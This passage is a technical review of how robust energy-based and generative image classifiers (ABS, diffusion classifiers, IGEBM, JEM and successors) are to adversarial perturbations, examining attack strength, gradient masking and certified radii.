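Yang and colleagues point out that certified monotone models require layers of a restricted form, and that the certification methods are difficult to apply to large networks. Guaranteed convergence alone gives no useful robustness if m is very small.

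### Predictive coding

Predictive coding networks also settle to an equilibrium, but their energy is the sum of squared prediction errors. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the error is the difference between the predicted and actual activity. During training, the program holds the image and the correct output fixed while the hidden layers settle, then changes the weights to reduce the remaining errors.

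Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, claim that predictive coding makes networks robust to disturbances, including changes to the input. Their main robustness theorem, however, is about changes to the weights. After a small shift away from a stable solution, further training brings the weights back at an exponential rate, up to a small remaining error. The theorem doesn't cover attacks that change an image, because these leave the weights unchanged. Their experiments measured clean accuracy and training speed on four image datasets and did not include adversarial attacks.

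The energy also suggests that settling offers no protection when such a network classifies a new image. With the output free, the top layer stops changing only when its prediction error is zero. The layer below then receives no error signal from above, so its own error must also be zero, and the same reasoning applies down to the image. The only settled state is therefore the one an ordinary forward pass produces. An attacker can skip the settling and apply PGD to that forward pass. Any additional robustness must come from the trained weights.

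Researchers have also added predictive feedback to networks that start with a forward pass. Mansingh and colleagues warn that some of the robustness reported for these networks was measured over very few time steps and could be misleading. More recently, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* claims robustness from "oscillatory predictive learning" and measures it with AutoAttack. The DEQ results show why such a test also needs attacks on intermediate states.

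Equilibrium propagation now works with larger datasets than the 2024 robustness tests used. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) includes experiments on ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. If the model uses the standard predictive coding energy, an attacker could evaluate the network without a settling loop, which would greatly reduce the compute needed for long PGD runs with many restarts.

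## Classifiers that fit a generative model of each class

A generative classifier has a model of what the inputs of each class look like, and it returns the class whose model fits the input best. Some designs run a separate search for every class to measure the fit, whereas an equilibrium network searches for one hidden state and reads the answer from it. To make the classifier label a "3" as an "8", an attacker has to change the image until it fits the model of 8s better than the model of 3s. Researchers hoped that this would take a change large enough for people to see.

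### Likelihood as an energy

A generative model of class y gives p(x | y), the probability density of the input x among inputs of that class. By Bayes' theorem, p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x), so setting

E(x, y) = −log p(x | y) − log p(y)

gives the Gibbs formula with Z(x) = p(x). If all classes are equally common, −log p(y) is the same for each and the classifier can ignore it.

These energies are more constrained than the logits of an ordinary classifier. Each density p(x | y) must integrate to 1 over all possible images, so a model that lowers the energy of some images has to raise it for others. In principle, this keeps the energy high for images unlike the training data.

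The exact likelihood p(x | y) usually takes too much computation. Designers replace its logarithm with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds log p(x | y), and use the negative of the bound as the energy. This can change the decision if the bound is looser for one class than for another. For example, if the true energies are 100 for the correct class and 103 for a wrong one, and the negative bound overstates them by 5 and 1 respectively, the classifier compares 105 with 104 and returns the wrong class.

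### Analysis by synthesis

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained one variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a short latent code z, and a generator G, which turns the code back into an image. The encoder is a neural network that an attacker could fool, so their classifier, called analysis by synthesis (ABS), does not use it at test time. It finds the code by descent instead. Apart from constants, the energy of class y is

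E(x, y) = min over z of [K(z) + ‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²)],

where K(z) penalises unusual codes and σ sets the weight of the reconstruction error. The classifier works as follows:

1. For each digit, try 8,000 random codes and keep the best.
2. Improve that code with 50 steps of gradient descent.
3. Compare the ten minimised energies and return the digit with the lowest.

The random codes reduce the risk that descent stops in a poor local minimum. ABS chooses the label by the quality of the reconstruction, whereas Defense-GAN passes the reconstructed image to an ordinary classifier that an attacker could still fool.

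### A limit on the slope

When x moves by r, its distance to the nearest image that a generator can produce changes by at most r. This 1-Lipschitz bound follows from the triangle inequality and holds however irregular the generator is, even if the distance from x to the generated image has many minima as a function of the latent code.

Let a be the distance from x to the correct digit's reconstruction and d the distance to the nearest image that any other digit's generator can produce. Ignoring the penalty K, the decision cannot change as long as

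r < (d − a) / 2,

which is the margin bound with L = 1. If a is 4 and d is 6, no change with an L2 length below 1 can alter the label. The penalty makes the guaranteed radius somewhat smaller.

The calculation requires the true minimum distance d. If the search misses the best code for a wrong digit, it overestimates d and therefore the safe radius. Schott and colleagues argue that the search is reliable because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions, but they do not prove that it finds the minimum. Their average lower bound on the MNIST test set is 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with the same clean accuracy of 99%.

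A nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the label of the closest training image, has the same limit on its slope, so any advantage ABS has over it must come from a larger difference between d and a. A good generator can increase this difference by matching new examples of its digit more closely than any training image does.

### Attacks on the digit classifier

Schott and colleagues attacked each model in many ways and kept the smallest successful change to each image. The table gives the median size of these changes. A second version of ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white.

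| Model | Clean accuracy | L2 | L-infinity | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Adversarial training (L-infinity) | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| ABS, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

ABS was the most robust model in L2, keeping 80% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1.5, compared with 53% for nearest neighbour and 35% for the adversarially trained network. Many of the adversarial examples that fooled it looked like a blend of two digits.

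ABS loses this advantage under per-pixel attacks. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, ABS kept 8% accuracy and the adversarially trained network kept 88%. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so these attacks can make an L2 change of up to 8.4, far more than ABS withstands. Rounding each pixel to black or white raises the accuracy of ABS to 77%, but it has a similar effect on an ordinary network, because most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white and must change by almost 0.5 to cross the threshold. Much of this gain is therefore specific to MNIST. Rounding also makes ABS less robust to L2 attacks, perhaps because small changes can push the few grey pixels across the threshold.

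The attacks on ABS relied on numerically estimated gradients, images made against other models, or methods that need only the predicted label. Schott and colleagues caution that the model's structure prevents the computation of gradients and may give it an unfair advantage. But an attacker does not need to differentiate through the search if it has found the minimum. A small change in z then has no first-order effect on the energy, and the slope in x is simply

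∇ₓE(x, y) = (x − G_y(z*)) / σ²,

where z* is the best code. The steepest way to reduce the difference between two class energies is therefore to move the image along the difference between their reconstructions.

Schott and colleagues designed a similar attack. It moves the image 1% of the way towards a wrong digit's reconstruction at each step, using the encoder to find the code quickly. The median successful change was 2.7. DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards an estimated decision boundary, needed a smaller change of 2.4 with numerical gradients. Running DeepFool with the formula above instead would show whether errors in the numerical gradients had protected the model.

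### Beyond handwritten digits

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) also found deep generative classifiers more robust than deep discriminative ones, which learn p(y | x) directly, and proposed three ways to detect attacks. It builds on the conjecture that adversarial examples lie away from the region that real data occupy, so a good generative model should give them a low likelihood. Simple generative classifiers such as naive Bayes are a poor test of this conjecture on photographs, because they classify even clean photographs badly.

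*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), by contrast, shows that even a nearly perfect model of each class cannot guarantee that a classifier will reject adversarial inputs with high probability. In its experiments, a generative classifier was robust on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

A generative classifier can have a high average likelihood and still classify some inputs wrongly. Suppose the model's density for each class is a mixture of 99% the true density and 1% an arbitrary one. This lowers the average log-likelihood by at most about 0.01 nats, which is negligible for an image. But where real images almost never occur, the arbitrary part can determine the energy and make a wrong class fit best. If adversarial examples lie in such regions, training for a high average likelihood does little to correct these errors.

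Maximum-likelihood training gives little weight to the label. A model that needs 3 bits for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image uses about 9,200 bits for the image, while choosing among ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits. A small relative error in modelling the background can therefore outweigh the evidence for the class. To study this problem, *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* introduces a dataset of MNIST digits on CIFAR backgrounds, where the images are hard to model but the digits are easy to recognise.

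In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10 photographs, ABS reached only 54% clean accuracy. Generative classifiers therefore needed a much better image model before anyone could fairly compare their robustness with that of ordinary networks.

### Scoring classes by denoising error

Diffusion models provided one. During training, the program adds Gaussian noise to images at many levels, and a network learns to predict the noise. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, used a model that also receives a class label. Its energy is the average prediction error,

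E(x, y) = average over t and ε of w_t ‖ε_θ(x_t, t, y) − ε‖²,

where ε is the added noise, x_t is the noisy image at level t, ε_θ is the network's prediction and w_t is a weight. The negative of this error approximates a lower bound on log p(x | y), up to a constant. To classify an image, the program computes the error with each label and returns the label for which it is lowest. This takes no search, and Chen and colleagues themselves describe the result as an energy-based model.

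They also calculated how an ideal diffusion model would behave and found 100% robust accuracy. However, this model minimises the error on the training and test images together. It scores each class by a weighted comparison with stored examples, which include the unattacked version of every test image. The result therefore shows that a classifier with the right examples can be robust, but not that a model trained on other images will be robust on the test images.

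The trained diffusion classifier was far from this ideal. To improve it, Chen and colleagues first adjust the input to lower its denoising error, without specifying a class. They take five gradient steps, each at one randomly chosen noise level, and change each pixel by at most 8/255, because a larger change could turn the image into an example of another class. The diffusion classifier then labels the resulting image.

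The main test used 512 CIFAR-10 images:

| Model | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% |
| Descent, then ordinary classifier | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% |
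| Descent, then diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% |

The combined diffusion system had the highest robust accuracy against per-pixel attacks, without training on adversarial examples. Adversarial training against L2 attacks was still slightly better under those attacks, but the diffusion system did well under both norms. It outperformed the network trained against per-pixel attacks by about 12 percentage points under L2 attacks, and the network trained against L2 attacks by about 22 points under per-pixel attacks.

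The score-based generative classifier in the table is strong evidence against the general claim that generative models make robust classifiers. It uses a closely related image model to compute log p(x | y) by integration, but the attacks defeated it completely. The training objective also matters. When Chen and colleagues trained a diffusion network with an ordinary classification loss, it reached 82.48% test accuracy but had no robustness, and the images it generated resembled noise.

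Averaging over noisy copies probably explains part of the diffusion classifier's robustness. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 is about eight times as large as a change of 8/255 in each pixel. But the small changes in an attack are coordinated, and together they can move the image by an L2 distance of 1.74, or seven standard deviations of the noise in that direction. An L2 attack of 0.5 moves the image by only two standard deviations, which may be why the classifier alone withstands the L2 attack much better than the per-pixel one.

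The combined system also did better on other datasets, but the samples were small. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, it had 53.12% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 42.67% for the best adversarially trained model. On 256 photographs from nine broad ImageNet categories, with a budget of 4/255, the figures were 58.40% and 56.64%, a difference of fewer than five images.

### How strong the attacks were

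Chen and colleagues used AutoAttack to search for adversarial examples. Computing an exact gradient through the preliminary descent requires second derivatives of the denoising error. This took too much memory for the five-step system, so they used BPDA instead.

The BPDA approximation could be checked against the exact gradient only in a version with one descent step. Robust accuracy was 69.53% with the exact gradient and 69.92% with BPDA, a difference of two images. BPDA therefore seems adequate for one step, but its error may grow over five steps because each step starts from the image the previous one produced.

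Several other checks gave evidence against severe gradient masking. When the gradient was computed repeatedly, the results pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 98%, and they were about as large as the gradients of adversarially trained networks. On 64 images, robust accuracy was the same whether gradients were averaged over one, five or ten random draws. Chen and colleagues also tried to find adversarial examples that already had a low denoising error, so that the descent would not change them. This attack reduced accuracy only to 77.54%, so it was weaker than BPDA.

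Two results still call for caution. In the system that combines descent with an ordinary classifier, averaging the error over all noise levels at each step, instead of choosing levels at random, reduced robust accuracy from 71.68% to 2.34%. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the smoothing effect of random noise levels and reject masking as an explanation. In a slower version of the diffusion classifier that evaluates each class separately, the same change reduced robust accuracy only from 80.07% to 73.24%, so most of that system's measured robustness does not depend on choosing noise levels at random.

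The diffusion classifier on its own had 93.55% accuracy both with and without an attack that distorts an image by shifting its pixels. The same attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks to about 5% or less. Increasing the permitted distortion until the attack succeeds would help show whether the diffusion classifier is unusually robust or the attack failed to optimise.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) describes a newer method that could make the exact attack on five steps practical. It stores only the images along the defender's search and recomputes each step during the backward pass, so the memory for the computation graph does not grow with the number of steps. Chen and colleagues had enough memory to differentiate through one step, so this method should let them differentiate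 through five. Du and colleagues found that exact gradients exposed weaknesses in diffusion and Langevin purification that approximate attacks had missed. Those systems pass the cleaned image to a separate classifier, so the size of the drop in accuracy does not carry over directly to a diffusion classifier.

The defence is slow. Evaluating every class separately took 9.76 seconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 0.01 seconds for an adversarially trained network. A modified diffusion network that predicts the noise for all classes at once cut the complete system's time to 1.43 seconds. Using fewer noise levels would save more time and barely affect clean accuracy, but it substantially lowers robust accuracy, so a speed comparison based on clean images alone would be misleading.

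### Certificates from added noise

Averaging over noise also limits the slope of the energy. If a network output jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, its average over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ rises gradually, with a maximum slope of about 0.4/σ. The same limit applies to any output between 0 and 1, in any number of dimensions, because moving x only shifts the bell curve that weights the average, and that curve's slope is known even if the network's is not.

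Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, used this fact to find a Lipschitz constant for the original diffusion classifier. But that classifier also evaluates images with very little noise, where the slope limit is weak (200 at σ = 0.002, compared with 1.6 at σ = 0.25). With the original weights, the average certified radius was 0.0002 in L2. Equal weights raised it to 0.009, and ignoring all noise levels up to 0.5 raised it to 0.156. With this proof, the radius cannot exceed about 0.39, even if the classifier is completely confident in one class.

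The actual surface may be much flatter than assumed in the proof, so the nearest successful attack may be well outside these small radii.

To get larger certificates, Chen and colleagues built a version that works with randomised smoothing:

1. Add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the image.
2. Use the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
3. Add more noise at several levels and measure, for each class, how closely the model recovers that estimate.
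4. Record the class with the smallest error as one vote.
5. Repeat with new noise and compute the certified radius from the votes.

This version omits the preliminary descent used in the 2023 system. The certified accuracy in the table is the share of 512 test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified L2 radius of at least the stated value. The ImageNet images were only 64 by 64 pixels.

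| L2 radius | CIFAR-10: certified (clean) | ImageNet: certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% (91.2%) | 46.3% (54.4%) |
| 0.5 | 70.7% (91.2%) | 38.3% (54.4%) |
| 0.75 | 54.5% (91.2%) | 35.2% (43.5%) |
| 1.0 | 38.2% (77.3%) | 32.8% (43.5%) |

DensePure, an earlier method that denoises each copy before an ordinary classifier labels it, certified 76.6%, 64.6% and 50.4% of CIFAR-10 images at the first three radii. Classifying with the diffusion model itself raised these figures by about four to six percentage points, even though Chen and colleagues used only a tenth as many votes.

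Clean accuracy falls at larger radii because certifying them requires more noise. With 10,000 votes and a permitted error rate of 0.1%, even a unanimous result at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of only about 0.8. Reaching 1.0 requires a larger σ, which hides more of the image. The CIFAR-10 column therefore combines results from different classifiers, and no single one achieves both 91.2% clean accuracy and 38.2% certified accuracy at radius 1.0.

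### What the certificate covers

The certificate rules out every attack on the smoothed vote within its radius, including attacks not yet invented, so it avoids the uncertainty about gradients. As with any randomised smoothing, the guarantee is statistical. It does not apply to the 2023 system with preliminary descent.

The certificate also gives little information about robustness at the usual per-pixel budget. A change of 8/255 in every CIFAR-10 value has an L2 length of 1.74, which exceeds the largest radius in the table. A certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers per-pixel changes only up to about 2.3/255, and a radius of 1.0 up to about 4.6/255. Shifting or distorting an image can produce a much larger L2 change, so the certificate usually does not cover these attacks either.

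Chen and colleagues recommend the original diffusion classifier for practical use because it can combine information from nearly clean and very noisy images, whereas the certified version uses only images with at least the chosen amount of noise. They expect the original to be more robust in practice despite its much smaller certificate, but they have not proven this.

Certification takes far more computation than a single prediction. Certifying each CIFAR-10 image took between 100 million and one billion network evaluations. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues first discard unlikely classes using a few noise levels, then compare the rest more carefully. This reduces the time for one image from about five weeks to 28 hours on a single graphics processor. They acknowledge that, at this speed, the benefits are mainly theoretical.

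## Image classifiers trained as energy models: IGEBM and JEM

A diffusion classifier scores an image by averaging denoising errors over many noisy copies. Two image models from 2019 instead learn the energy directly and compute it in a single network evaluation. *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) introduced the first, which later papers call IGEBM, and Grathwohl and colleagues introduced the second, JEM, later that year. Neither group trained on adversarial examples, but both reported considerable robustness. A 2021 re-measurement found robust accuracy of 32% for IGEBM and only 6% for JEM.

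### Contrastive training

An energy E(x) for images defines p(x) only up to the constant Z, which nobody can compute, but training needs only the gradient of log Z. For a real image x⁺, the gradient of −log p(x⁺) with respect to the weights θ is

∇θ E(x⁺) − average of ∇θ E(x⁻),

where the average covers images x⁻ drawn from the model's own distribution. Each training step therefore lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of generated ones.

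Langevin dynamics generates the images x⁻. On CIFAR-10, IGEBM runs 60 steps per training update and JEM runs 20. About 95% of the searches start from an earlier sample kept in a buffer, and the rest start from random noise. A sample in JEM therefore goes through about 20 searches, or 400 steps, before noise replaces it. If a search ends in a false minimum, the next update raises the energy there. As in structured prediction networks, training doesn't correct false minima that the searches don't reach.

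These searches are close to plain gradient descent. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and in the exact theory JEM's step size of 2 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, but JEM uses 0.01. With the correct amount of noise, the gradient would barely affect the path. Grathwohl and colleagues accept that the result is no longer a valid sampler of p(x).

### Separate energies and shared logits

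IGEBM has one output, the energy. The class label sets scaling factors and offsets inside the network, so IGEBM evaluates the network once per class and picks the class with the lowest energy. Training compares real images of a class only with samples generated for that class, so each class has its own unknown constant Z_y. A correct comparison between equally common classes would use E(x, y) + log Z_y. If log Z is 3 higher for cats than for dogs, comparing the energies alone biases every choice between the two by 3 units towards cat. This helps explain why IGEBM classified only 49.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

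JEM uses the logits of an ordinary classifier and splits the joint probability into two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x).

JEM trains the first part with the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can be computed exactly. It trains the second part contrastively, using the energy E(x) derived from the logits. JEM reached 92.9% clean accuracy. An ordinary classifier with the same network design reaches 95.8% with batch normalisation and 93.6% without it. JEM also leaves out batch normalisation, so the contrastive term lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained JEM class by class, as in IGEBM, accuracy fell to 30.1%.

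However, the contrastive term constrains E(x), whereas an attacker exploits the difference between two class energies. The slope of E(x) is

∇E(x) = −Σ p(y | x) ∇f_y(x), summed over the classes y,

so an unlikely class contributes almost nothing to it. Suppose the correct logit is flat and 7 units above a wrong one, which gives the wrong class a probability of 0.0009. If the absolute slopes of the wrong logit add up to 500, they contribute less than 0.5 to the summed slopes of E(x). But an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise that logit by about 15.7, more than twice the gap. E(x) can therefore look flat at a photograph that is easy to attack.

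At the attacked image in this example, E(x) is about 8.7 lower than at the original. Contrastive training would correct this low energy if a Langevin search reached the same region, which may be why JEM is somewhat more robust than an ordinary classifier even without refinement. But the searches don't target the area around any particular photograph. An attack that instead lowers the correct logit raises E(x), so it doesn't create the low energy that contrastive training corrects.

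### Limits on slope and energy size

Du and Mordatch found that sharp changes in the energy's gradient made Langevin sampling unstable. They therefore applied spectral normalisation to every layer, which divides a layer's weights by an estimate of their largest singular value. This restricts how steeply the energy can change with the image. They also added a penalty of

α (E(x⁺)² + E(x⁻)²), with α = 1 on CIFAR-10,

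because training otherwise preserved the difference between real and generated images while the energies themselves drifted to unmanageable values.

Only the limit on slope directly makes an attack harder. The penalty on energy size may even shrink the energy gap. It helps with testing, though, because small energies keep the class probabilities away from 0 and 1, so PGD is unlikely to stall on a zero gradient as it did on the rescaled two-class model.

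Spectral normalisation alone does not give IGEBM a useful certificate. The CIFAR-10 network has six residual blocks, each of which adds its input to its output. Even if the layers inside a block never enlarge a change in the input, the block can double it, so six blocks allow a 64-fold increase. The learned scaling factors and the final summation over image positions can increase it further. Du and Mordatch introduced spectral normalisation to stabilise sampling and did not calculate a certified radius.

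### IGEBM's original test

At test time, IGEBM refined the image before classifying it. For each of the ten classes, it ran 10 Langevin steps from the input on that class's energy, changing each pixel by at most 0.03 (about 7.7/255) in total. It then returned the class with the lowest final energy. The refinement could not fully undo a pixel change larger than that limit.

Du and Mordatch attacked IGEBM with 20 steps of PGD, using the negative class energies as logits. They reported that it was more robust than an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues at L-infinity budgets above 13/255. IGEBM's accuracy under attack could not be expected to exceed its clean accuracy of 49.6%, so its advantage began only where the other network's accuracy had fallen below that level.

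The two papers describe the strength of this attack differently, but their accounts are compatible. Grathwohl and colleagues describe the main attack, which used the energies of the unrefined image and gave the attacker no access to gradients through the refinement. Du and Mordatch write that they also ran PGD with the sampling included, as an additional check, and that it was less successful.

That check is weak evidence of robustness, though. An attacker who differentiates through the refinement has more information about the defence than one who does not, so a good attack should do at least as well. If the attack does worse, that suggests its optimisation failed, perhaps because the noise changed the gradient from run to run or because the gradient deteriorated over ten steps. Du and Mordatch do not report averaging over the noise.

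Grathwohl and colleagues repeated the test with a stronger attack, taking gradients through ten refinement steps, which narrowed IGEBM's advantage but did not remove it. IGEBM was more robust than adversarial training only above 18/255, and more robust than JEM only above 12/255. The 18/255 threshold may partly reflect a different adversarially trained network. Under L2 attacks, IGEBM overtook adversarial training at a budget of 280 and JEM at 525, or about 1.1 and 2.1 if these values are in units of 1/255.

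### JEM's original tests

Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM with 0, 1 and 10 refinement steps. JEM runs a single refinement per image by descending E(x), whereas IGEBM runs a separate one for every class. JEM's approach takes less computation but can reinforce a mistake. A step that lowers E(x) moves the image along the sum of p(y | x) ∇f_y(x), so it mainly raises the logit of the class that the model already favours. If an attack has given the wrong class a probability of 95%, refinement may make the model even more confident in that class. Refinement has a better chance of helping when the image lies just past the decision boundary.

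The white-box attack differentiated through all the refinement steps and used EOT, averaging the log-probabilities over five refinements. It ran 40 PGD iterations from each of 20 random starts per image. With ten refinement steps, this takes 40,000 Langevin steps per image for a single budget, not counting backward passes, and the program also searched for the smallest successful budget. The test therefore covered only 300 images, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about ±6 percentage points. Averaging over ten refinements instead of five made almost no difference for the version with one refinement step, and took too long to test for the version with ten.

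Even without refinement, JEM was more robust than the ordinary classifier, and its robustness increased with the number of refinement steps. Adversarial training was better at many attack budgets. But each adversarially trained network had been trained against the type of attack used to test it, whereas the same JEM network was tested against both L-infinity and L2 attacks.

To check for gradient masking, Grathwohl and colleagues also used two attacks that need no gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The pointwise attack searches over individual pixels. PGD outperformed both, which is evidence that its gradients were useful. This doesn't show that PGD came close to the worst case, because both alternatives can be weak against a classifier whose predictions vary with random noise.

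Grathwohl and colleagues also generated adversarial examples against a version of JEM without refinement and tested them on versions with 1 and 10 refinement steps. Refinement restored the correct label for many of them. But if the attack stopped at the smallest successful change, as in their other PGD tests, this test has the same weakness as Krotov and Hopfield's transfer test, so the full-gradient results are more informative about robustness.

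Another experiment started from random noise and changed the pixels until the model gave the class "car" a probability above 90%. With the ordinary classifier, the resulting images still looked like unstructured noise. With an adversarially trained network, they had some structure but did not look realistic, while JEM's images showed recognisable features of cars. Krotov and Hopfield had earlier found a similar difference in associative memories with high powers in their energy functions.

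JEM's training directly prepares it for this test, because some of the Langevin searches used in training also start from noise, and training raises the energy of the unrealistic images they reach. An attack on a photograph starts from an image that already has low energy and needs to change it only slightly. Good behaviour on images made from noise is therefore little evidence of robustness near real images.

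Grathwohl and colleagues expected more refinement steps to increase robustness further but lacked the computing power to test this. Longer refinement can change what an image shows. When Du and Mordatch started sampling from clean test images, the object changed in about 10% of cases. During JEM's training, samples nearly always looked like frogs after short searches and like cars after long ones. A test of longer refinement would therefore also have to report clean accuracy.

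### The 2021 re-measurement

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, compared IGEBM and JEM under 20-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They mainly studied how adversarial training enables classifiers to generate images, and used the two models as baselines for JEAT, which adds adversarial training to JEM.

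| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 | Share of clean accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGEBM | 45.06% | 32.19% | 71% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 6.11% | 7% |

IGEBM classified five times as many attacked images correctly as JEM, but only half as many clean images. Neither is nearly as robust as a good adversarially trained network. In the tests of deep equilibrium models, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept about 54% accuracy under 10-step PGD at the same perturbation budget.

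Zhu and colleagues tested the published JEM model with a standard evaluation method but do not say whether refinement was on. It was probably off, because a standard evaluation passes the image through the network once, and they mention neither Langevin steps at test time nor averaging over noise. They also cite another group's result of 9.29% accuracy for JEM under the same attack, which confirms that accuracy was low but does not show whether refinement was on.

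The earlier curves also suggest that Zhu and colleagues tested JEM without refinement. When Grathwohl and colleagues attacked both models with ten refinement steps, IGEBM overtook JEM only above 12/255, so JEM was at least as robust at 8/255. Zhu and colleagues found IGEBM far ahead at that budget. Both results can be correct if Zhu and colleagues did not use refinement. Refinement would then provide most of JEM's robustness at 8/255, and the network alone would be only slightly more robust than an ordinary classifier, which kept just 0.12% accuracy in a separate test by Zhu and colleagues at the same budget.

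If refinement was on, the results conflict, and the attack by Grathwohl and colleagues may have been too weak. The 6.11% figure therefore cannot replace the earlier result for ten refinement steps, but it rules out a strong claim that energy training alone makes the network robust. Testers could settle this by attacking the published model at 8/255 with and without refinement, using the same images and differentiating through every refinement step.

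The IGEBM result is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues don't describe how they tested this model. Their clean accuracy is 4.5 percentage points below the figure from Du and Mordatch, so the weights, image processing or refinement may have differed. They report only PGD results, and testing with gradient-free attacks and more restarts would show whether 32.19% is reliable.

If the figure is correct, the limit on slope is a plausible reason for IGEBM's advantage, because spectral normalisation restricts all the class energies, including those of unlikely classes, which JEM's contrastive term barely affects. But the models also differ in architecture, training loss and clean accuracy, and neither group measured robustness after removing spectral normalisation from IGEBM or adding it to JEM.

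### JEM++ and the quality of sampling

JEM's training often diverged, which forced Grathwohl and colleagues to restart it. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, made it more stable with three changes:

- They limit each pixel's gradient in a Langevin step, because failed runs had produced images with extreme pixel values.
- They start new searches from random images with the average colours and variation of a real class, instead of from uniform noise. This also makes it possible to use batch normalisation.
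- They reuse the gradient from the later layers for several small updates of the image, which reduces the number of full network evaluations.

With 10 full evaluations per search, training took 20 minutes per pass through the data instead of 30, and clean accuracy rose to 93.5%. With 20 evaluations, clean accuracy reached 94.1%.

Under white-box PGD, JEM++ was about as robust as JEM in both norms. Both models were more robust than the ordinary classifier and less robust than adversarially trained networks. Yang and Ji do not mention test-time refinement in this comparison. More stable training and searches that start closer to real images therefore improved classification without making the model much harder to fool.

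Yang and Ji expected energy training to give robustness because it resembles adversarial training. If the noise is ignored, the contrastive part of the objective is

max over θ of [min over x of E(x) − E(xʳ)],

where xʳ is a real image. Both methods search for an input by gradient descent or ascent and then correct the network there. But the search in this formula can end anywhere in image space and does not involve a label. In adversarial training, the search stays within the perturbation budget of a labelled image and looks for the change that most damages its classification. The resemblance is therefore too loose to predict robustness at a given budget.

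### SADA-JEM and flatness in the weights

Yang, Su and Ji (2022), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-based Models*, found that JEM's training ends in very sharp optima. Their version, SADA-JEM, looks for flatter ones with sharpness-aware minimisation:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε).

Here ε is a change to the weights, not the attacker's budget, and L is the training loss. Each update moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. SADA-JEM also no longer uses cropped and padded images to fit p(x), but still uses them for the classification loss. Its clean accuracy was between 95.5% and 96.1%, depending on the number of Langevin steps, compared with 96.2% for an ordinary classifier.

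A loss that is flat in the weights can still be steep in the image. For example, the score wx has slope x with respect to the weight w, and slope w with respect to the input x. If w = 1,000 and x = 0.001, changing w by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.00001, while changing x by 0.01 moves it by 10.

The two kinds of flatness are related in the first layer. If W is its weight matrix, changing the image from x to x + δ has the same effect on that layer's output as adding

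W δ xᵀ / ‖x‖²

to W. A loss that tolerates this change in the weights therefore also tolerates the change δ to that image. But sharpness-aware training uses one change in the weights for a whole batch of images, whereas an attacker chooses a different δ for each image. The worst weight change for the batch may be harmless to a particular image that a suitable δ would break.

Yang, Su and Ji report that SADA-JEM was notably more robust than JEM. The connection through the first layer makes some improvement plausible, and smoother training or the change in data augmentation may also have contributed. However, JEM is a weak baseline if its network alone keeps only 6.11% accuracy at 8/255. Comparing SADA-JEM with adversarial training under the same attack would better show how far flatness in the weights helps.

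### How much JEM varies between runs

*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) reports a replication of JEM on CIFAR-10. Two runs with the original sampling method reached accuracies of 92.88% and 92.45%, close to the published 92.9%. Two more runs used a different sampler that alternates noisy and noise-free steps. All four runs diverged between epochs 115 and 132. In the two divergences recorded in detail, accuracy fell to between 12% and 24%.

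The study tested image generation and the detection of unfamiliar images, but did not measure JEM's robust accuracy under adversarial attack. Its results still matter for refinement because they show how unreliable E(x) can be. Knopov measured how often a photograph of a house number had a higher energy than a CIFAR-10 image, where 50% is chance. In the first run, this share fluctuated between 42% and 57%. In the second, it was 34% at epoch 45 and 61% at epoch 120. At many checkpoints, the model gave the unfamiliar photographs lower energies on average than the images it had trained on.

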